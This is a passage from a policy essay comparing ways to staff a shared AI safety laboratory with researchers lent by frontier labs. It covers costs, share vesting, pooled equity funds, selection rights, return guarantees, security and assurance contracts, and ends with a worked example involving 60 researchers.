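Some supporters would keep companies at a distance. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists features that a European network of AI laboratories considers essential to CERN's success, including taking only public money to protect its decisions from private interests. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens also want Europe to copy CERN's independence faithfully, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). The frontier labs could still lend researchers to such a centre, but they could not fund it and would have little say in what their researchers did there.

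### What the proposals offer researchers

Juijn and colleagues give the most detailed budget. They estimate that a European laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, with a central estimate of €31.5 billion. That includes €13 billion for chips and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year. They chose the number of chips to compete with the leading companies by 2026, so a laboratory that started now would probably need more.

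Average pay of €500,000 is roughly an eighth of Ruth's $4.5 million a year in salary and shares. But the laboratory doesn't have to pay everyone the same. If it paid 100 people €4 million a year each, it would have €1.1 billion a year left for the other 2,900, or about €380,000 each. Doubling everyone's pay would add only 14 per cent to the total cost. The budget could therefore cover a hundred researchers like Ruth, if European governments were willing to pay a public employee €4 million a year.

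Juijn and colleagues want separate leaders for research, infrastructure and politics. The research leaders would attract other scientists, while the head of infrastructure would probably have to come from a large technology company. Besides Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, they cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency appointed as a scientific director. Bengio was still at his institute in Montreal in November 2025. His case suggests that a body can benefit from a famous scientist's name without getting all of his time, which helps recruitment more than research.

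The same think tank's later blueprint offers ambitious researchers more freedom. Programme directors would choose their own partners and award grants, much as they do at DARPA, the American defence research agency. The International Center for Future Generations warns that the laboratory will fail if it is bound by the hiring rules that hamper other European institutions. The job might suit Ruth if she wanted to run her own programme, but agencies of this kind usually give projects five to seven years, far longer than her lab would lend her.

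Juijn and colleagues do not mention secondment, vesting or a right to return when they discuss leadership, talent and costs. They seem to expect researchers to resign.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of middle-sized powers "call home" leading researchers with large salaries and an inspiring mission. By the paper's count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian who has worked in San Francisco for ten years and doesn't want to leave. The paper also suggests that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite ample computing power and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. If that is right, computing power may be necessary to attract such people but is far from enough.

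Brundage's plan would give researchers better access to models. Rival companies would test one another's systems, and outside scientists could study the internal workings of frontier models on site or through specially designed connections. Brundage thinks a central role in such a project could bring prestige, but doesn't discuss pay, shares or how employers would release their researchers.

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, warns that a public body would depend on the labs for access to the most capable models and the data behind them, and that being "behind the curve" could put some researchers off. It therefore calls for incentives that can compete with private industry, though it gives no figures. It also worries that safety researchers who moved to a new centre would be less able to notice risks inside the labs.

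A much smaller institution could avoid most of these difficulties. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, or roughly $860,000 per scholar. They would study companies' incentives and whether safety rules change behaviour, so they would not need access to private models. Economists and political scientists could do this work without asking a lab for anything, but Ruth could not do her own work there.

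### Five designs compared

A joint laboratory borrows researchers from labs full-time, an independent institute hires them, and a short joint project takes a few weeks of their time. In a visiting scheme, researchers spend part of each year on shared work while their labs keep paying them. A mandated body gets its staff because a regulator requires labs to provide them or a government makes staffing a condition of public support.

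| Design | Cost to the lab | Equity | Secrecy | Appeal to researchers | Checks on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory with lent staff | High, because people are away for a year or more | Safe if vesting continues, but creates a conflict of interest | Difficult, because people go back to a rival | Strong if they get current models and a good job afterwards | The host can interview and refuse |
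| Independent institute with direct hires | High, and the lab cannot refuse | Researchers lose unvested shares | Simpler for staff, but labs may refuse access | Strong for those who want independence | The leader chooses everyone |
| Visiting researchers paid by their labs | Moderate | Unaffected | Moderate, if visitors see only older models | Strong, because they keep their jobs and teams | Good if each lab owes a specific piece of work |
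| Short joint projects | Low | Unaffected | Easiest, because the question limits what people need to see | Strong, but too brief for hard problems | The result is public, but individual effort is not |
| Mandated body | High, but similar for every lab | The rules could require continued vesting | The government could require access | Weak for people who did not choose to go | Weak if the rules only count heads |

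The joint laboratory is best suited to problems that one person has to think about for months. Its weakness is that it most needs the researchers whose absence would most harm their own labs.

An independent institute is the only one of the five designs that doesn't need a manager's consent, but the more people it hired from the labs, the less willing the labs would be to let it study their models.

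Labs give up less under visiting schemes, but the shared work is the easiest thing to postpone when a launch runs late. Scheduling visits in longer blocks should help. If a researcher spends every Friday on the shared project, her lab can cancel one Friday at a time with little objection, but recalling her in the middle of a three-month stay would obviously breach the agreement.

Short projects have the best record so far. But all the labs have to accept the research question in advance, and they are unlikely to pick one whose answer could embarrass them.

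A mandate could weaken one of a manager's main reasons for refusing to lend a strong researcher, which is that the lab would lose ground to its rivals. It would lose less ground if they all had to lend comparable people at the same time. An American mandate would not bind Chinese labs, though, and no mandate could make researchers contribute, since they could resign or turn up and do very little.

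Public money would probably influence AI labs less than it influenced SEMATECH's members, since Anthropic alone is worth more than a trillion dollars. Governments may be able to offer other things, such as power and physical security at a data centre, which Brundage suggests companies could share while keeping separate chips. A government could limit that offer to labs that release the researchers a shared laboratory asks for. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are currently planning their standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, so it will not be able to require labs to provide staff.

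A visiting scheme with a small core of full-time assignees looks the most promising of these options. The core would work on problems that need long concentration, and the visitors would bring fresh knowledge from the labs. An independent institute should decide whether a model is safe to release, because assignees would have a financial interest in the answer.

### Continued vesting or a pooled share fund

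If Ruth's shares keep vesting while she is away, she loses nothing by going, but her wealth still depends on one of the four companies she is studying. A pooled fund would spread that interest across all four. Each lab would give an independent trustee shares equal in value to those its assignees were due to receive. The trustee would pay every assignee in an equal mix of the four companies' shares, on her original vesting dates.

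Ruth's $12 million would become $3 million in each lab. If she reported a flaw that cut her own lab's share price by 10 per cent, she would lose $300,000 instead of $1.2 million. She would lose the same amount if the flaw were in a rival's model, so she would have no financial reason to go easier on one lab than on another.

The fund doesn't remove the financial interest the labs share. If her finding led to regulation that cut all four share prices by 10 per cent, she would still lose $1.2 million. The fund could also attract the wrong people. If her own lab's shares doubled and the others stayed flat, she would have $15 million from the pool, compared with $24 million if she had kept her own shares. A researcher who believed in her lab would be reluctant to join, while one who expected it to fall behind would be eager to.

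Continued vesting is simpler and should be good enough for people building tools that every lab can use. The pooled fund makes more sense for people who compare the labs' models, if they cannot avoid owning shares.

### The right to choose assignees

MCC and SEMATECH could both turn down people their members offered. That protects a host from bad researchers but doesn't get it the best ones. If a lab has 20 interpretability researchers and offers the five it ranks tenth to fourteenth, the host can't get anyone better than the tenth, however carefully it interviews them.

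The host would do better to choose from all 20 except a few whom the lab could protect. If the lab could protect three, the host might get the fourth best. The National Hockey League has staffed new teams similarly, letting each existing team protect a limited number of players and the new team pick from the rest. The rules could also require a lab to drop each person from its protected list after a year. Ruth's manager could then keep her through the launch, but he couldn't use later launches as an excuse to keep her longer.

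A protected list would help rivals decide whom to recruit, so only the host's director should see it. A harder problem is that the director knows less about the researchers than their managers do, so she might use her first choice on a celebrated scientist who hasn't worked on a training run for years. She could reduce that risk by asking researchers at each lab, in confidence, which colleagues they would most want on a difficult project.

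### Guaranteed return and promotion

A lab can easily promise Ruth a job at her old grade, but she also wants the promotion she would have earned by staying. The lab could tie her promotion to those of similar colleagues. Suppose five people at her level had the same performance ratings as she did when she left. If at least three of them were promoted while she was away, she would be promoted too and receive the typical new share grant.

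This would protect Ruth's title and pay, but probably not her influence. Somebody else would have run her team for a year or two, and the lab would find it hard to demote him if he had done the job well. It could keep its promise as written and still give Ruth a senior title with nothing important to do. Shorter stays would help more than stricter wording, because a lab can manage with a temporary head much more easily for one year than for two.

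### Working inside the labs' secure sites

A shared laboratory that held copies of four labs' newest models would be a very attractive target for thieves. Juijn and colleagues propose dividing it into two security tiers. The upper tier should withstand insiders, criminal gangs and most operations by leading state hackers. Some of its precautions, such as occasional tests of employees' integrity, might put researchers off.

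They suggest putting interpretability research in the lower, more open tier. That would work for public models or the laboratory's own. But to study the internal states of a rival's newest model, Ruth would have to handle some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Brundage suggests separating secrets so that no single leaker could reveal them all, but concedes that this might make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

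The labs could instead keep their models where they are and let the researchers travel. Each lab would set aside a fixed amount of computing power for visitors, and the shared laboratory's director would decide who used it. Ruth could then use a rival's current model on the rival's own machines.

But the rival would control the building, the computers and the logs. It could see what Ruth was testing, learn of an embarrassing result before her colleagues did, and find technical reasons to delay her work. A written allowance of computing hours would make delays easier to prove but not prevent them.

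Travelling between sites would also split up the group. The Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations argues that the leading companies made their breakthroughs by bringing elite researchers and large computers together. Assignees could keep some of that benefit by spending most of their time at a common office and visiting a lab only when an experiment required it.

### Commitments that bind once enough rivals join

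No lab wants to lend its best people and then find that its rivals have kept theirs. Brundage suggests an assurance contract, in which each lab's promise takes effect only once enough others have made the same promise.

In the contribution model's starting case, each lab gains 126 if the four act separately and 288 if all of them send researchers of quality 24. If the contract binds only when all four sign, a lab that refuses gets 126, so it does better by signing.

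If only three labs have to sign, however, each lab would prefer to stay out while the others sign. The three that signed would do best by sending researchers of quality 18. A fourth lab that stayed out and sent researchers of quality 6 would gain 342, compared with 288 if it joined.

The members could refuse to share results with a lab that stayed out. On the model's figures, a lab that worked alone would then gain only 18, or 50 if it also kept its own results from its rivals, so that r fell to zero. Either way, it would have a strong reason to join. But withholding safety research from a lab that trains powerful models could be disastrous, because a serious accident there would harm people everywhere. The alternative is to require every lab to sign, which gives each of them a veto.

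An assurance contract also doesn't cover what happens after everyone has signed, so a lab could still send weak researchers. Starting small would help the other labs find out whether one had. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a partnership among American allies that would begin with a pilot project and expand depending on the results. Labs could similarly start by lending two researchers each for six months, and add more only if the host had got most of the researchers it asked for.

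### An illustration with 60 researchers from four labs

In this invented design, four labs with 100 safety researchers each agree to staff a joint laboratory. Each lab sends 15 people, five full-time for a year and ten for three months a year over two years. On a typical day, 20 full-time assignees and 10 visitors would be at work, the equivalent of 30 full-time researchers.

The laboratory hires its own director and about 20 engineers, lawyers and other support staff. The director must be a scientist the researchers already respect. The agreement takes effect only when all four labs have signed, and it starts with a six-month pilot of eight people. The laboratory grows to 60 people only if the director gets at least six of the eight people she first asks for.

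The director first asks researchers in confidence which colleagues they rate most highly. She then privately approaches the people she wants, and contacts their lab only after they agree to join. This order shows her whether a refusal came from the researcher or their manager. Each lab may protect up to ten people from recruitment, each for no more than a year. The director publishes how many willing researchers each lab released and how many it held back, without naming them.

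| | Full-time, with current models | Full-time, with older models | Visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 8, two from each lab | 12, three from each lab | 40, ten from each lab |
| Length of stay | One year | One year | Three months a year for two years |
| What they may see | Internal states of a rival's current model, at the rival's site, for one approved question | Internal states of all four labs' year-old models | Internal states of all four labs' year-old models |
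| Terms of return | Old team, but no work on training the lab's next model for three months | Old team at once | Old team after each stay |

The labs keep paying their own researchers. If the average researcher earns $500,000 in salary and $2 million in vesting shares, the 30 full-time equivalents cost $75 million a year, or about $19 million per lab. The labs would have paid that anyway, so their loss is the work these researchers would have done at their own labs. Each lab also pays a cash fee of $10 million a year. About $18 million of the combined $40 million would buy each full-time equivalent, at list prices, as much AI use as OpenAI's median researcher had in October 2026. The rest would cover the support staff and a modest office. Experiments on the labs' own models would run on computing power that the labs set aside.

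Everyone's shares continue to vest, because the laboratory builds methods and outside evaluators decide whether a model is safe to release. An independent lawyer checks papers for trade secrets and must reply within two weeks. A lab may ask her to remove a technical detail, but it may not block a finding just because it is embarrassing.

Each lab is also responsible for one shared tool, which has to work on the other three labs' models. One lab might build a detector for false answers, and another a test for sabotage. If a lab sent weak researchers, its rivals would be the first to notice that its tool didn't work.

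In the first year, Ruth's manager protects her because of the launch. He can't protect her again in the second, so she joins as one of the eight researchers with access to current models. She takes her detector to a rival's site, where it catches only 60 per cent of false answers, and spends several months finding out why. The lawyer clears an explanation that leaves out the rival's training recipe, and all four labs receive an improved detector. Ruth then returns to her team, having been away half as long as a typical SEMATECH assignee. While she was away, $4 million of her shares vested.

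If a lab wanted its researcher back early, it would have to pay the shared laboratory $1 million for each month she had left. This rule is easier to enforce than a deposit that depends on the quality of the research, because everyone can see whether she is there. A lab with a real emergency would pay, and the money could help bring in a replacement.

This design would still miss some of the strongest researchers. The four labs could protect 40 people in any one year, probably including many of those the director most wanted. A manager could also make it known that he would think less of anyone who accepted her offer. If about half of the researchers she approached at three labs agreed to come, but only one in ten at the fourth, she would have good reason to suspect that managers there were discouraging people from accepting.
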